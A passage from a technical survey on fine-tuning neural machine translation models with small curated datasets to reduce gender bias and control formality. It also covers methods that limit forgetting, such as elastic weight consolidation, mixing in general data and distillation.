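| Natural sentences and their reversed versions | 77.2 | 70.6 | 57.3 |

The natural sentences worked about as well as the templates in two languages and less well in French. A set of at most 1,041 natural sentences therefore did far better than the 54,000 biography sentences. The comparison is rough because the studies used different baselines, but it suggests that the biographies worked less well because they lacked matched pairs about professions, not because they were natural text.

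Natural sentences also did less damage to general translation quality, probably because they came from the model's own training data. Templates are still much easier to control. Saunders and colleagues chose them over Wikipedia text for V1 to V4 partly because the fixed format made tags easy to add. With natural text, someone has to find every word in both languages that depends on a person's gender, and software doesn't do this reliably.

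### Why errors matter more in a small set

One faulty pair among 388 is the same share of the data as about 45,000 faulty pairs in a corpus of 17.5 million. A single mistake may still do little harm, but mistakes that repeat a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn it.

This seems to have happened in Naik and colleagues' French set. One original sentence was "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing." The software changed "he" to "she" in the English and made the client feminine in the French, but it left the French pronoun *il* ("he"). Other pairs had similar faults. After fine-tuning, the model often translated "she" as *il*, even when it correctly made the professions feminine. Neither the baseline nor the models fine-tuned without these sentences made this mistake.

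The opposite error, "he" translated as *elle*, did not appear. The sentences taken from the corpus contained "he" about three times as often as "she", so reversing them created far more false pairs of "she" and *il*. Naik and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly by retraining the model without the faulty pairs. WinoMT would not have revealed the problem because it checks only the profession.

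A larger set can have the same problem. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, fine-tuned a medical translation model on 28,600 English–German pairs from journal abstracts. When a journal article is not in English, medical databases add an English translation of its title in square brackets. Some English sentences therefore began with a title that had no counterpart in the German. About 1,300 pairs, fewer than one in twenty, contained such bracketed text.

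That was enough to make the model behave erratically whenever a title was in brackets. It translated a title about work-related strain and sleep quality as the single word *Zusammenfassung*, German for "summary". A title about compression garments for canoeists became a plausible sentence about a study of canoeists, with no mention of the garments. A reader who doesn't know English would be much less likely to notice the second error. Removing the brackets from the input seemed to improve the translations, which suggests that the brackets had become a trigger.

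Filtering out all the bracketed sentences raised BLEU by 0.3 points from German into English but lowered it by 0.4 points from English into German, apparently because the discarded pairs also contained useful medical language. That loss is a reason to correct faulty pairs instead of deleting them, which is practical with a few hundred sentences but not with millions.

### Sentences written by language models

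Researchers now also use large language models to write such sets. Zahraei and Emami (2025) did so in *Translate With Care*, for translation into English from six languages, including Turkish, Persian and Finnish, in which the same pronoun can mean "he" or "she". They prompted GPT-4 to imitate a group of experts correcting each other and to write English sentences about pairs of people. They checked and edited the output, keeping 3,436 sentences, and four annotators wrote 514 more. Google Translate then translated the sentences into each of the six languages, and the annotators corrected the translations.

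Zahraei and Emami used 1,810 of the GPT-4 items for training. They tripled the number by varying the order of the people, the punctuation and the sentence structure, so that the model would not overfit to one pattern. They kept the human-written sentences for testing.

After fine-tuning, the translation model mBART-50 handled the pronoun correctly in 87.6 percent of the test sentences, compared with 35.4 percent for GPT-4. Much of this gap comes from the set's convention that "one" is the correct pronoun when the context leaves a person's gender open, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster." The fine-tuning data included this usage, whereas nothing in particular would have led GPT-4 to adopt it. GPT-4 was slightly better when the context did settle the gender. A small set can therefore be very effective at teaching a model the preferences of the people who made the set, including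 debatable ones.

Machine-written sentences can also carry over the bias the set is meant to remove. Naik and colleagues got worse results when they used translation models to produce their gender-reversed sentences, possibly because those models had the same bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a language model went through repeated rounds of training on synthetic text, and the gap between its predictions for women and men widened in most of the professions listed. For comedians, it grew from 0.10 to 0.19 over five rounds.

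Rewriting existing sentences gives the language model less freedom than writing new ones. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to rewrite a selected part of a speech translation model's training data, then fine-tuning on the rewritten data. Such training data often comes from machine translation and inherits its gender errors. The makers of a matched set can also choose how many women and men appear in each profession and leave only the wording to the language model.

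### Gender-neutral forms

A set that teaches neutral language needs more human judgment, because there is often no single correct translation. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) describes GeNTE, a collection of 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. Professional translators wrote the neutral versions. *FairTranslate* (2025) offers 2,418 English–French pairs about occupations, which human annotators labelled as male, female or inclusive. Both datasets were made for testing, so anyone who fine-tunes a model on them needs a different test afterwards.

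Current models may need examples of neutral wording. Savoldi, Negri and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, found that language models can recognise when a neutral translation is appropriate but don't produce one consistently. If the set contained only neutral sentences, though, the model might start to use neutral forms for people whose gender is clear. Including gendered sentences as well would give it a contrast to learn from.

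Work on Polish shows how a small set can fall short. For *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) had two annotators rewrite Polish texts in inclusive language and a third person review the results. The annotators could name both genders, as in *szli i szły*, the masculine and feminine forms of "they walked", or choose a collective noun such as *kadra* ("staff").

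Wróblewska and Żuk fine-tuned the language model Bielik-11B on 1,728 translation pairs, all from European legal acts. Its BLEU score rose from 47.6 to 55.2 for translation from inclusive Polish into English, but fell from 41.5 to 34.3 in the other direction, where the model has to produce the inclusive forms itself. They concluded that the set was too small and too uniform for translation into inclusive Polish.

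They then trained the model on a much larger set of about 23,500 pairs, which matched varied Polish texts written by people with English translations by a language model. On the same test, BLEU into Polish stayed at 34.3. The score on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, recovered about half of its earlier loss. Both measures can penalise acceptable inclusive wording, so neither suits this task well.

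## Fine-tuning on the small set

Once the small trusted set is ready, the engineer mainly has to choose how far each update may move the parameters and how many updates to run.

### The procedure

The learning rate determines how far one update moves the parameters. In the usual schedule for a Transformer, it rises over the first few thousand updates and then falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of updates so far. Tomalin and colleagues trained their English–German baseline for 300,000 updates. On this schedule, the rate after 300,000 updates is a fifth of the rate after 12,000.

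Saunders and Byrne started fine-tuning from the low learning rate reached at the end of training instead of resetting it. After a reset, the learning rate would have climbed back towards its peak, and 388 nearly identical sentences could have changed the parameters a lot.

In their follow-up study, Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned for 64 updates on batches of 256 tokens, or 16,384 tokens in all. If a template sentence takes about eight tokens, each update covers about 32 sentences and the whole run goes through the set about five times. The original training, on a corpus of 17.6 million sentence pairs, used 300,000 updates on batches of about 4,000 tokens. That comes to 1.2 billion tokens, roughly 73,000 times as many as in the fine-tuning. Tomalin and colleagues say fine-tuning takes less than a minute, compared with hours or days for training a new model.

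Fine-tuning is similarly quick for ordinary domains. Saunders cites a 2016 study by Servan and colleagues, in which fine-tuning took less than one percent of the time needed to retrain on the old and new data together and achieved a large part of the improvement.

### When to stop

The loss on the small set is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can keep falling while the model gets worse at translating everything else. Saunders and Byrne therefore watched a validation set of ordinary sentences, separate from the final test, and stopped when BLEU on it had fallen by 5 percent, or about 2 points for a model that scores 42.7. This rule limits the damage to general translation but sets no target for the improvement in gender. It also doesn't use WinoMT, so the engineer doesn't tune the stopping point to that test.

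A fixed number of updates is simpler, but someone has to find a good number first. Saunders and colleagues chose 64 updates because that had worked well with the earlier sets. They adjusted the number for sets of a different size, such as V3, which has about 30 percent more tokens.

For comparison, Saunders and Byrne also trained a version to convergence, the point at which the loss on the handcrafted set almost stops falling. Long training on a tiny set is risky. In her survey, Saunders describes experiments in which researchers adapted a model to a few dozen sentences chosen to resemble the one they wanted to translate. The translation got worse if the resemblance was weak and the learning rate or the number of passes was too high.

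### Results for German, Spanish and Hebrew

The table shows Saunders and Byrne's results without any protection against forgetting. The last four columns are WinoMT scores, in which ΔG and ΔS should be close to 0 and M:F close to 1.

| Language | Fine-tuning | BLEU | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | M:F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None (baseline) | 42.7 | 60.1 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| German | No-overlap set | 40.6 | 71.2 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
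| German | Handcrafted set, stopped at 5% | 40.8 | 78.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| German | Handcrafted set, to convergence | 36.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Spanish | None (baseline) | 27.8 | 49.6 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Spanish | No-overlap set | 26.5 | 64.1 | 9.5 | −10.3 | 2.4 |
| Spanish | Handcrafted set, stopped at 5% | 26.7 | 68.6 | 5.2 | −8.7 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | Handcrafted set, to convergence | 25.3 | 72.4 | 0.8 | −3.9 | 1.5 |
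| Hebrew | None (baseline) | 23.8 | 51.3 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 2.2 |
| Hebrew | No-overlap set | 23.1 | 56.5 | −6.2 | 28.9 | 0.8 |
| Hebrew | Handcrafted set, stopped at 5% | 22.9 | 65.7 | −3.3 | 20.2 | 0.9 |
| Hebrew | Handcrafted set, to convergence | 22.5 | 72.6 | −4.2 | 21.0 | 1.0 |

With the 5 percent rule, accuracy rose by 18.2 points in German, 19.0 in Spanish and 14.4 in Hebrew. All three models then scored higher than any of the four commercial systems tested in 2019. BLEU on the final test sets fell by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

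Training to convergence added another 7.0 points of accuracy in German, 3.8 in Spanish and 6.9 in Hebrew. German reached 85.3, not far from the 93.8 that a model would score by getting every man and woman right but none of the neutral people. BLEU fell by a further 4.3 points in German and 1.4 in Spanish, but only 0.4 in Hebrew, so stopping early made much more sense for German than for Hebrew. Penalising changes to important parameters can also reduce the loss of BLEU.

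Saunders and Byrne describe the improvement as consistent across all the WinoMT measures and all three languages, but ΔS in Spanish moved further from zero, from 2.0 to −8.7. The baseline's 2.0 was misleadingly good, but a ΔS of −8.7 still means the fine-tuned model was less accurate when a person's job fitted the stereotype, and Saunders and Byrne don't explain why.

In Hebrew, fine-tuning removed the masculine default but left most of the stereotyping in place. The converged model produced masculine and feminine forms in equal numbers, yet it was still 21 points more accurate for people whose gender matched the stereotype for their job. These figures don't measure the effect on the second person in each sentence, whom the model may wrongly give the same gender as the first.

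### How much of the gain is vocabulary

The no-overlap set leaves out all 86 professions that also occur in WinoMT. Fine-tuning on it raised accuracy by 11.1 points in German, 14.5 in Spanish and 5.2 in Hebrew. These gains are 61, 76 and 36 percent of those from the full set, and the drop in BLEU was similar. Most of the improvement in German and Spanish therefore didn't require training on the job titles in the test.

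In Hebrew, most of the improvement did depend on the profession words, or on something else missing from the replacement sentences about tall men and women. The likely reason is the small Hebrew corpus, which has only 185,000 sentence pairs, all from TED talks. Saunders and Byrne started from the parameters of their English–German model to get a better baseline, but the Hebrew training data will still have contained few words for women in particular professions.

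Learning these words is useful in itself. As Tomalin and colleagues point out, some gendered terms may be too rare in the original data, and fine-tuning can make up for that.

The no-overlap set doesn't separate the two perfectly. The researchers removed only exact English matches, so if WinoMT contained "physician" and the profession list contained "doctor", the sentences about doctors would have stayed in. The model could then have trained on *Ärztin* before the test.

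### Why so few examples can be enough

Fine-tuning on 388 sentences can outweigh training on 17.6 million, most likely because the model can already produce both masculine and feminine forms, and fine-tuning only has to change which one is more probable. Tomalin and colleagues found *Ärztin* 35 times in the 5 percent sample of the German corpus, which suggests about 700 occurrences in the whole corpus. The model has therefore had many chances to learn the word and the grammar that goes with it.

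Some arithmetic shows how small the necessary change could be. Before choosing a token, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, *s*. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*Arzt*) / P(*Ärztin*) = e^(*s*(*Arzt*) − *s*(*Ärztin*))

For simplicity, this treats each word as a single token. If *Arzt* has a probability of 0.96 and *Ärztin* 0.04, the ratio is 24 to 1 and the scores differ by about 3.2.

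Suppose the pronoun "she" reduces this difference by 2. *Arzt* is still ahead by 3.3 to 1, so decoding will pick it. If fine-tuning strengthens the effect of "she" from 2 to 4, *Ärztin* leads by 2.2 to 1 and the output changes. The 194 feminine sentences all push in this direction, and a stronger response to "she" could help with professions that none of them mention.

Saunders and Byrne did not test this explanation directly, but one result from the follow-up study is relevant. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences with gender tags and also tested them on WinoMT without tags. The fine-tuned models only chose among gendered variants of the baseline's translations.

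| Fine-tuning set | Pronoun in the set | German accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 60.1 | 49.6 |
| V1: "the trainer (M) finished his work" | Yes | 81.5 | 67.3 |
| V4: "the trainer (F), the choreographer (M)" | No | 60.5 | 48.5 |

The V4 set contains as many feminine job titles as masculine ones, but fine-tuning on it brought practically no improvement when the test sentences had no tags. Seeing more feminine forms was therefore not enough. The V1 model improved because its training sentences linked those forms to "his" and "her", which also occur in the test. This fits better with the idea that fine-tuning on the handcrafted set strengthens the model's response to pronouns than with the idea that the set simply makes feminine nouns more common.

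In *Domain adapted machine translation*, a study of ordinary domain adaptation, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024) deliberately caused forgetting by fine-tuning a German–English model on several kinds of text for 20,000 steps. They then examined which words had changed in its translations of news.

One model was fine-tuned on a translation of the Koran that contains "pleased" 90 times and "satisfied" only 3 times. Before fine-tuning, the model used "satisfied" 11 times in the news test. Afterwards it used "pleased" in 10 of those places and "happy" in the other. It kept using "water", because the Koran text contains no more frequent alternative. It also replaced "England" with "United Kingdom" in 10 of 14 cases, although the Koran text contains "United" and "Kingdom" only separately. The model must have learned from its original training that the two names occur in similar contexts.

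These changes look like shifts between words that the model already considered almost equally likely. They weren't always harmless, because "week" also became "month". The experiment ran for far more than 64 updates and didn't involve gender, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

The no-overlap results are also consistent with this explanation, but they allow another one. German forms many feminine job titles by adding *-in*, and the model generates words in pieces. It could have learned from *Trainerin* to add the ending to any profession, including some whose feminine form it had never seen. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare professions whose feminine form occurs in the original corpus with professions whose feminine form doesn't.

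If the explanation is right, a small set should work less well when the model has to produce something it has rarely seen. This may be why Wróblewska and Żuk's small set failed to teach a language model inclusive Polish.

### Formal and informal "you"

The same method works for formality. English has one word for "you", but a translator into German has to choose between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*. The English sentence often doesn't indicate which is right, so a user needs a way to specify it.

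Nadejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) published *CoCoA-MT*, a set of English sentences with a formal and an informal translation of each, in six target languages. In German, "Are you sure?" becomes *Sind Sie sich sicher?* in the formal version and *Bist du dir sicher?* in the informal one. After fine-tuning on such data, their models produced the requested formality 82 percent of the time on text from the same domains and 73 percent on text from other domains, while overall translation quality stayed about the same.

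*Sockeye 3* (2022), which describes a translation toolkit, repeats the experiment and gives the recipe:

1. Put a marker for "formal" or "informal" in front of each English sentence, to match its translation.
2. Add an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs, without markers, from the original training data.
3. Fine-tune the finished model on the mixture.
4. When translating, put the marker for the desired form in front of the input.

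The English is identical in both versions, so the marker is the model's only signal for which translation to produce. The gender tags in V2 work the same way. The ordinary sentences in the second step protect against forgetting.

The labelled sets were about as small as the handcrafted gender set. IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, a competition at an annual translation conference, supplied 400 labelled pairs each for German, Spanish and Hindi and 1,000 for Japanese. The *Sockeye 3* baselines had trained on 10 to 20 million pairs. Fine-tuning changed their BLEU scores on news little, from 42.1 to 41.4 in German, 35.1 to 35.0 in Spanish, 10.0 to 9.9 in Hindi and 21.7 to 22.2 in Japanese. The approach was good enough for the organisers to use it again as a baseline in a later round, the *Formality track*.

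Where no labelled pairs exist, researchers can search ordinary corpora for formal and informal sentences. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) lists grammatical rules for finding them. For example, an Italian sentence with *tu* counts as informal, and one with *lei* or *voi* as formal. The German rule treats any second-person plural as formal. This would include *ihr*, which people use when talking to several friends, so researchers would still have to check the results before calling them a trusted set.

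Automatic labelling allows much larger collections. In *FAME-MT Dataset*, Wiśniewski, Rostek and Nowakowski (2024) labelled 11.2 million translations as formal or informal, covering eight European target languages.

A large language model may not need fine-tuning for this purpose. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used written instructions to control the formality of Gemma-3-27B's translations. The translations also reflected how formal people tend to be in online forums in each language, which a choice between "formal" and "informal" can't express.

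### Adapting to one speaker

*Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) treated each person as a separate domain. The same English sentence can need a different French translation depending on who says it. "I went home" is *Je suis rentré à la maison* if a man says it and *Je suis rentrée à la maison* if a woman does. "I do drug testing" becomes *Je teste des médicaments* for a doctor and *Je dépiste des drogues* for a police officer.

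The data came from TED talks by about 1,800 speakers, averaging about 94 sentences per talk. Fine-tuning a whole model for each speaker would have been wasteful, since each copy had 47 million parameters and took up 188 megabytes. It would also have risked overfitting on so little text.

Instead, each speaker has a list of numbers, one for every word in the 40,000-word vocabulary. The model adds each number to its word's score before calculating the probabilities, so a positive number makes the word more likely throughout that speaker's translations and a negative one makes it less likely. The list amounts to 0.09 percent of the model's parameters. In a more compact version, each speaker has only ten numbers, which determine how to mix ten lists that all speakers share.

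They also tried a simpler method, in which a special token at the start of the translation identifies the speaker. These are the BLEU scores for translation from English:

| Method | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker information | 38.05 | 39.89 | 26.46 |
| Token for the speaker | 38.85 | 40.04 | 26.52 |
| Full list for each speaker | 38.54 | 40.30 | 27.20 |
| Ten numbers for each speaker | 39.01 | 39.88 | 26.94 |

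The gains are modest, at most one point. Some of them probably come from the topic, since the test and training sentences come from the same talks, and a speaker who discusses proteins will do so throughout. Michel and Neubig therefore repeated the experiment with speeches by 747 speakers in the European Parliament. German BLEU rose from 26.04 to 26.87 with ten numbers per speaker.

This experiment helps explain why small sets can work. The list of numbers can only shift probabilities between words the model already knows. It can't teach the model grammar or new words, yet it was enough to improve the translations.

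Such a list would not solve the gender problem in WinoMT, however, because it would raise the score of *Ärztin* by the same amount whether the English sentence had "he" or "she". The correct gender depends on the sentence, so fine-tuning has to change the parts of the network that connect the pronoun to the noun.

### Adapters and LoRA

The storage and memory needed for full fine-tuning are a bigger concern with large language models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, and every fully fine-tuned copy takes up another 14. Training needs several times that much memory. Engineers therefore often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones.

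An adapter is a small extra layer between the existing layers of the network, and only the adapter changes during fine-tuning. Saunders describes this approach as effective when the domain of a text is known in advance, because the system can then switch to the right adapter.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds no layers. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

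*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as *W*. Training normally starts with *B* set to zero, so the model's output is unchanged at first. After training, the engineer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, so the model runs as fast as before.

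The rank limits what kind of change LoRA can make. If fine-tuning on a small trusted set mainly strengthens the model's response to a pronoun, a low rank may well be enough. Learning a new set of word forms could need a higher rank.

LoRA and adapters work with the same small sets as full fine-tuning. Both can also be used with preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A matched set already contains such pairs. For an English sentence about a female trainer, *die Trainerin* is preferred and *der Trainer* is rejected.

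An engineer can remove an adapter or an unmerged LoRA and recover the old model exactly, because the original parameters are unchanged. Being able to remove the addition doesn't prevent forgetting while it is in use, and a gender adapter would have to stay in use for every text.

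## Limiting the loss of general translation quality

Fine-tuning on the handcrafted set lowered the German BLEU score by 1.9 points with early stopping and by 6.2 without it. To reduce this drop further, it helps to know what the model loses and which properties of a dataset make the loss worse.

### What an adapted model forgets

Saunders and DeNeefe studied both questions in the experiment that produced the Koran model. They fine-tuned copies of two general models, one for German into English and one for English into Japanese, on eight kinds of text, for 20,000 steps each. The table shows how far BLEU on general news fell after fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of the model's output vocabulary that occurs at least once in the fine-tuning text.

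| Fine-tuning text | Sentence pairs | BLEU lost | Vocabulary covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (German–English) | 223,000 | 5.0 | 52% |
| Koran (German–English) | 18,000 | 22.3 | 23% |
| Law (German–English) | 467,000 | 4.7 | 59% |
| Medicine (German–English) | 248,000 | 8.3 | 48% |
| Subtitles (German–English) | 500,000 | 5.7 | 62% |
| TED talks (English–Japanese) | 220,000 | 4.8 | 62% |
| Wikipedia on Kyoto (English–Japanese) | 427,000 | 2.0 | 72% |
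| Business dialogue (English–Japanese) | 20,000 | 7.0 | 29% |

BLEU doesn't show which words a model stops getting right after fine-tuning. It also understates the damage, because newly correct words offset newly incorrect ones. Saunders and DeNeefe therefore counted only the tokens that the general model had used correctly and the adapted model did not. After fine-tuning on the Koran, these made up 25 percent of all tokens in the reference translations. For the other seven kinds of text, the figure was between 7 and 16 percent.

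The adapted models usually replaced the lost word with one of similar meaning, and the new word always occurred in the fine-tuning data. The model trained on the medical text, which contains "million" 464 times but never "billion", translated billions as millions. Similarly, the model trained on the Koran text, which contains "month" 35 times but never "week", changed "week" to "month".

Many of the replacements come from different contexts. The Koran model used "web" for "Internet", although the Koran text mentions only a spider's web. The medical model used "match" for a game, although the medical text contains "match" only as a verb. The software model replaced "Trump" with "Donald", which appears seven times in the software text, twice for the computer scientist Donald Knuth and five times as part of a name like MacDonald. The German source words were often different too, so a word's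 frequency on the target side of the training text can be enough to cause the error.

BLEU counts all wrong words alike, so a one-point drop may be harmless or may include some serious mistakes. Someone has to read the changed translations to find out which.

### Why some datasets do more damage

The smallest dataset in each language pair caused the largest loss of BLEU, but across all eight datasets Saunders and DeNeefe found no significant correlation between the number of sentences and the loss. When they cut the other German–English sets down to about the size of the Koran text, the losses rose to between 10.4 and 14.4 points. This shows that size matters, but the losses were still far below the 22.3 points lost with the Koran text.

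Vocabulary coverage predicted the loss better. Its rank correlation with the loss was 0.7 for BLEU and 0.9 for COMET, where 1 would mean that lower coverage always went with a larger loss. These correlations come from only eight datasets, and the BLEU loss was larger with the subtitles than with the legal text, even though the subtitles covered more vocabulary.

The link is plausible because, at each position, a training update raises the score of the reference token and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never occurs in the new data therefore only has its score lowered. If "week" and "month" had similar scores before, and only "month" occurs in the new data, the model eventually prefers "month".

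This effect can also be useful. In a brief experiment, Saunders and DeNeefe continued training an English–German model on general text from which they had removed every sentence with the informal "you". The model then produced only formal translations.

They tested nothing as small as the 388 template sentences, so any conclusion about that set is an inference. The German model that Saunders and Byrne used has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The German side of the set consists of 388 job titles and a few fixed words. Even if every title contained three tokens found nowhere else in the set, the set would cover less than 4 percent of the vocabulary, compared with 23 percent for the Koran.

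On that reasoning, training on the template set should make the model forget very quickly per update, and the damage stays small because the run is short. The set should also cause particular errors. Every German sentence in it contains *beendete* ("finished"), so the model may start to use that word where *abschloss* or *fertigstellte* would be better. Comparing how often the template's words appear in ordinary translations before and after fine-tuning would be an easy way to check for this.

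In a related explanation, Saunders and Byrne attribute the fall in BLEU to the template sentences being new to the model and all having much the same length and structure. When they fine-tuned the German model on gendered sentences from its own training data, together with gender-swapped versions, BLEU fell by only 0.2.

Short sentences may themselves harm general translation quality. Fine-tuning on the shortest subtitles lowered BLEU by 30.4 points, compared with 11.5 for a random selection of similar size. But many of the shortest pairs were mismatched, and the loss was 15.1 points once Saunders and DeNeefe had filtered the pairs for quality. For legal text, choosing the shortest sentences made practically no difference. A clean template set should avoid the largest losses.

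### Elastic weight consolidation

If fine-tuning does harm by moving parameters that the model needs for other sentences, one remedy is to make those parameters expensive to move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

- L is the ordinary loss on the small set.
- θⱼ is the current value of parameter number *j*, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the baseline model. The squared difference is zero at the start and grows as the parameter moves away in either direction.
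- Fⱼ is the parameter's importance, known as its Fisher information. It estimates how sharply the loss on the original kind of data would rise if this parameter moved. Engineers calculate it once, before fine-tuning, from a sample of that data.
- λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. At zero, the formula is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, hardly anything moves.

The symbol Σⱼ means that the penalty adds up over all parameters.

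As an invented example, suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*, both 0 in the baseline. The loss on the small set is (*a* + *b* − 2)², which is zero whenever *a* and *b* add up to 2. If *a* has an importance of 10 for ordinary translation and *b* has an importance of 0.1, the damage to ordinary translation is roughly 10*a*² + 0.1*b*².

| Training, with λ = 1 | *a* | *b* | Loss on small set | Damage |
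|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.1 |
| Same penalty for both (F = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| EWC (F = 10 and 0.1) | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Without a penalty, both parameters move equally far, because changing either one fits the small dataset equally well. An equal penalty restricts both, so the model learns less and still loses a good deal of general translation quality. With EWC, *b* accounts for nearly all of the change and *a* barely moves. Raising λ to 10 would stop *b* at about 1, and the model would learn only half of what it should.

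The example suits EWC because it includes a parameter that the model can change with almost no loss of general translation quality. If the new behaviour depends on the same parameters as ordinary translation, the penalty can protect general quality only by limiting how much of the new behaviour the model learns.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation* (Thompson et al., 2019) adapted elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for translation. EWC preserved most of the general quality that ordinary fine-tuning would have lost, without reducing quality in the new domain. Saunders and Byrne then used it with the handcrafted gender set. Their figures without EWC come from the runs that stopped when BLEU had fallen by 5 percent.

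| Language | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, no EWC | BLEU, EWC | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, no EWC | Accuracy, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 60.1 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| Spanish | 27.8 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Hebrew | 23.8 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 51.3 | 65.7 | 65.2 |

In German, EWC cut the loss of BLEU from 1.9 points to 0.5, but 4.1 of the 18.2 points gained in gender accuracy were lost. In Spanish and Hebrew, it roughly halved the BLEU loss and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In Hebrew, however, most of the progress against stereotypes was lost with EWC. ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, fell from 26.4 to 20.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 25.3 with EWC.

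It isn't clear how much of the German result required EWC. Saunders and Byrne's runs without it stopped at the 5 percent mark or later, and stopping earlier would, like EWC, have kept more BLEU and gained less accuracy. They also chose the strength of the EWC penalty partly based on WinoMT accuracy, the score they then reported, so the trade-off between BLEU and accuracy may look slightly better than it is.

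### Mixing in ordinary sentences

A simpler way to maintain quality on ordinary sentences is to keep training the model on some of them. Chu, Dabre and Kurohashi (2017) called this "mixed fine tuning" in *An Empirical Comparison of Simple Domain Adaptation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, where their main concern was overfitting. The engineer first trains a general model to convergence, then continues training it on a mixture of general and new sentences, repeating the new ones so that the general ones don't dominate the training.

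Saunders and DeNeefe compared several ways of choosing the general sentences. In the common method, the engineer adds one randomly chosen general pair for every new pair. Their own "Minimal Mix-in" adds a general pair only if its translation contains a token that the set doesn't have yet, and stops when the set covers the vocabulary. For legal text, it added 17,485 pairs instead of 467,309. In six of the eight domains, the minimal mix was less than a tenth the size of the random one.

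| Added general data | BLEU lost on news, German–English | BLEU lost on news, English–Japanese | BLEU gained in new domain, German–English | BLEU gained in new domain, English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Random, one for one | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Minimal Mix-in | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Random, same size as minimal | 2.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

These are averages over the domains. The one-for-one mixture protected general translation quality best but also weakened the adaptation. The minimal mix gave most of that protection and kept nearly all the gains in the new domain. The worst word replacements also disappeared. The medical model had lost 18 correct uses of "billion", but it lost none with the minimal mix.

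The last row weakens the case for choosing sentences by vocabulary. A random sample of the same small size did about as well, although it covered only 65 to 70 percent of the vocabulary. Saunders and DeNeefe point out that both samples covered nearly all the words in the news test, and that the vocabulary-based sample includes some sentences chosen for tokens so rare that they hardly matter. For most purposes, a few thousand random sentences are probably enough. With much smaller samples, less than 1 percent of the data in most domains, forgetting increased again.

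The minimal mixes for German–English contained about 16,600 to 22,800 pairs, which would outnumber a set of 388 template sentences by around fifty to one. An engineer would have to repeat the templates many times or use a smaller general sample. The smaller sample may be enough, as it was in the *Sockeye 3* formality recipe, which used equal numbers of labelled and ordinary pairs.

There is some evidence that mixing works better than EWC. *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison by Hasler and colleagues, in which a fairly simple mixing strategy balanced old and new domains better than EWC. The two methods can be combined, since mixing changes the data and EWC changes the loss.

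### Learning from the frozen baseline

Distillation keeps an unchanged copy of the baseline, called the teacher, during fine-tuning and trains the new model to give similar probabilities. An ordinary reference contains one token at each position, so training on it counts every alternative as wrong. The teacher might give *Arbeit* a probability of 0.7 and *Werk* 0.2 as translations of "work", and a model trained to match those figures keeps *Werk* as a likely alternative.

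Lee and colleagues used distillation when they fine-tuned multilingual models to translate gender correctly. Their loss has three parts:

L = (1 − α) L_MT + α L_KD + λ L_GC

L_MT is the usual translation loss, and L_KD measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's. L_GC is the gender term. It adjusts the encoder so that sentences about women get embeddings similar to each other, as do sentences about men, and the two groups move apart. The researchers set α to 0.4 and λ to 1.

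The choice of α matters because the teacher has the bias the engineer wants to remove. Suppose the reference for a female doctor is *Ärztin*, and the teacher gives *Arzt* a probability of 0.96 and *Ärztin* 0.04. With α at 0.4, the sum of the first two terms is lowest when the model gives *Ärztin* a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.62, so the model still picks the right word. Above an α of about 0.52, the sum is lowest when *Arzt* is more probable. Using the teacher only on sentences that don't involve gender would avoid this conflict.

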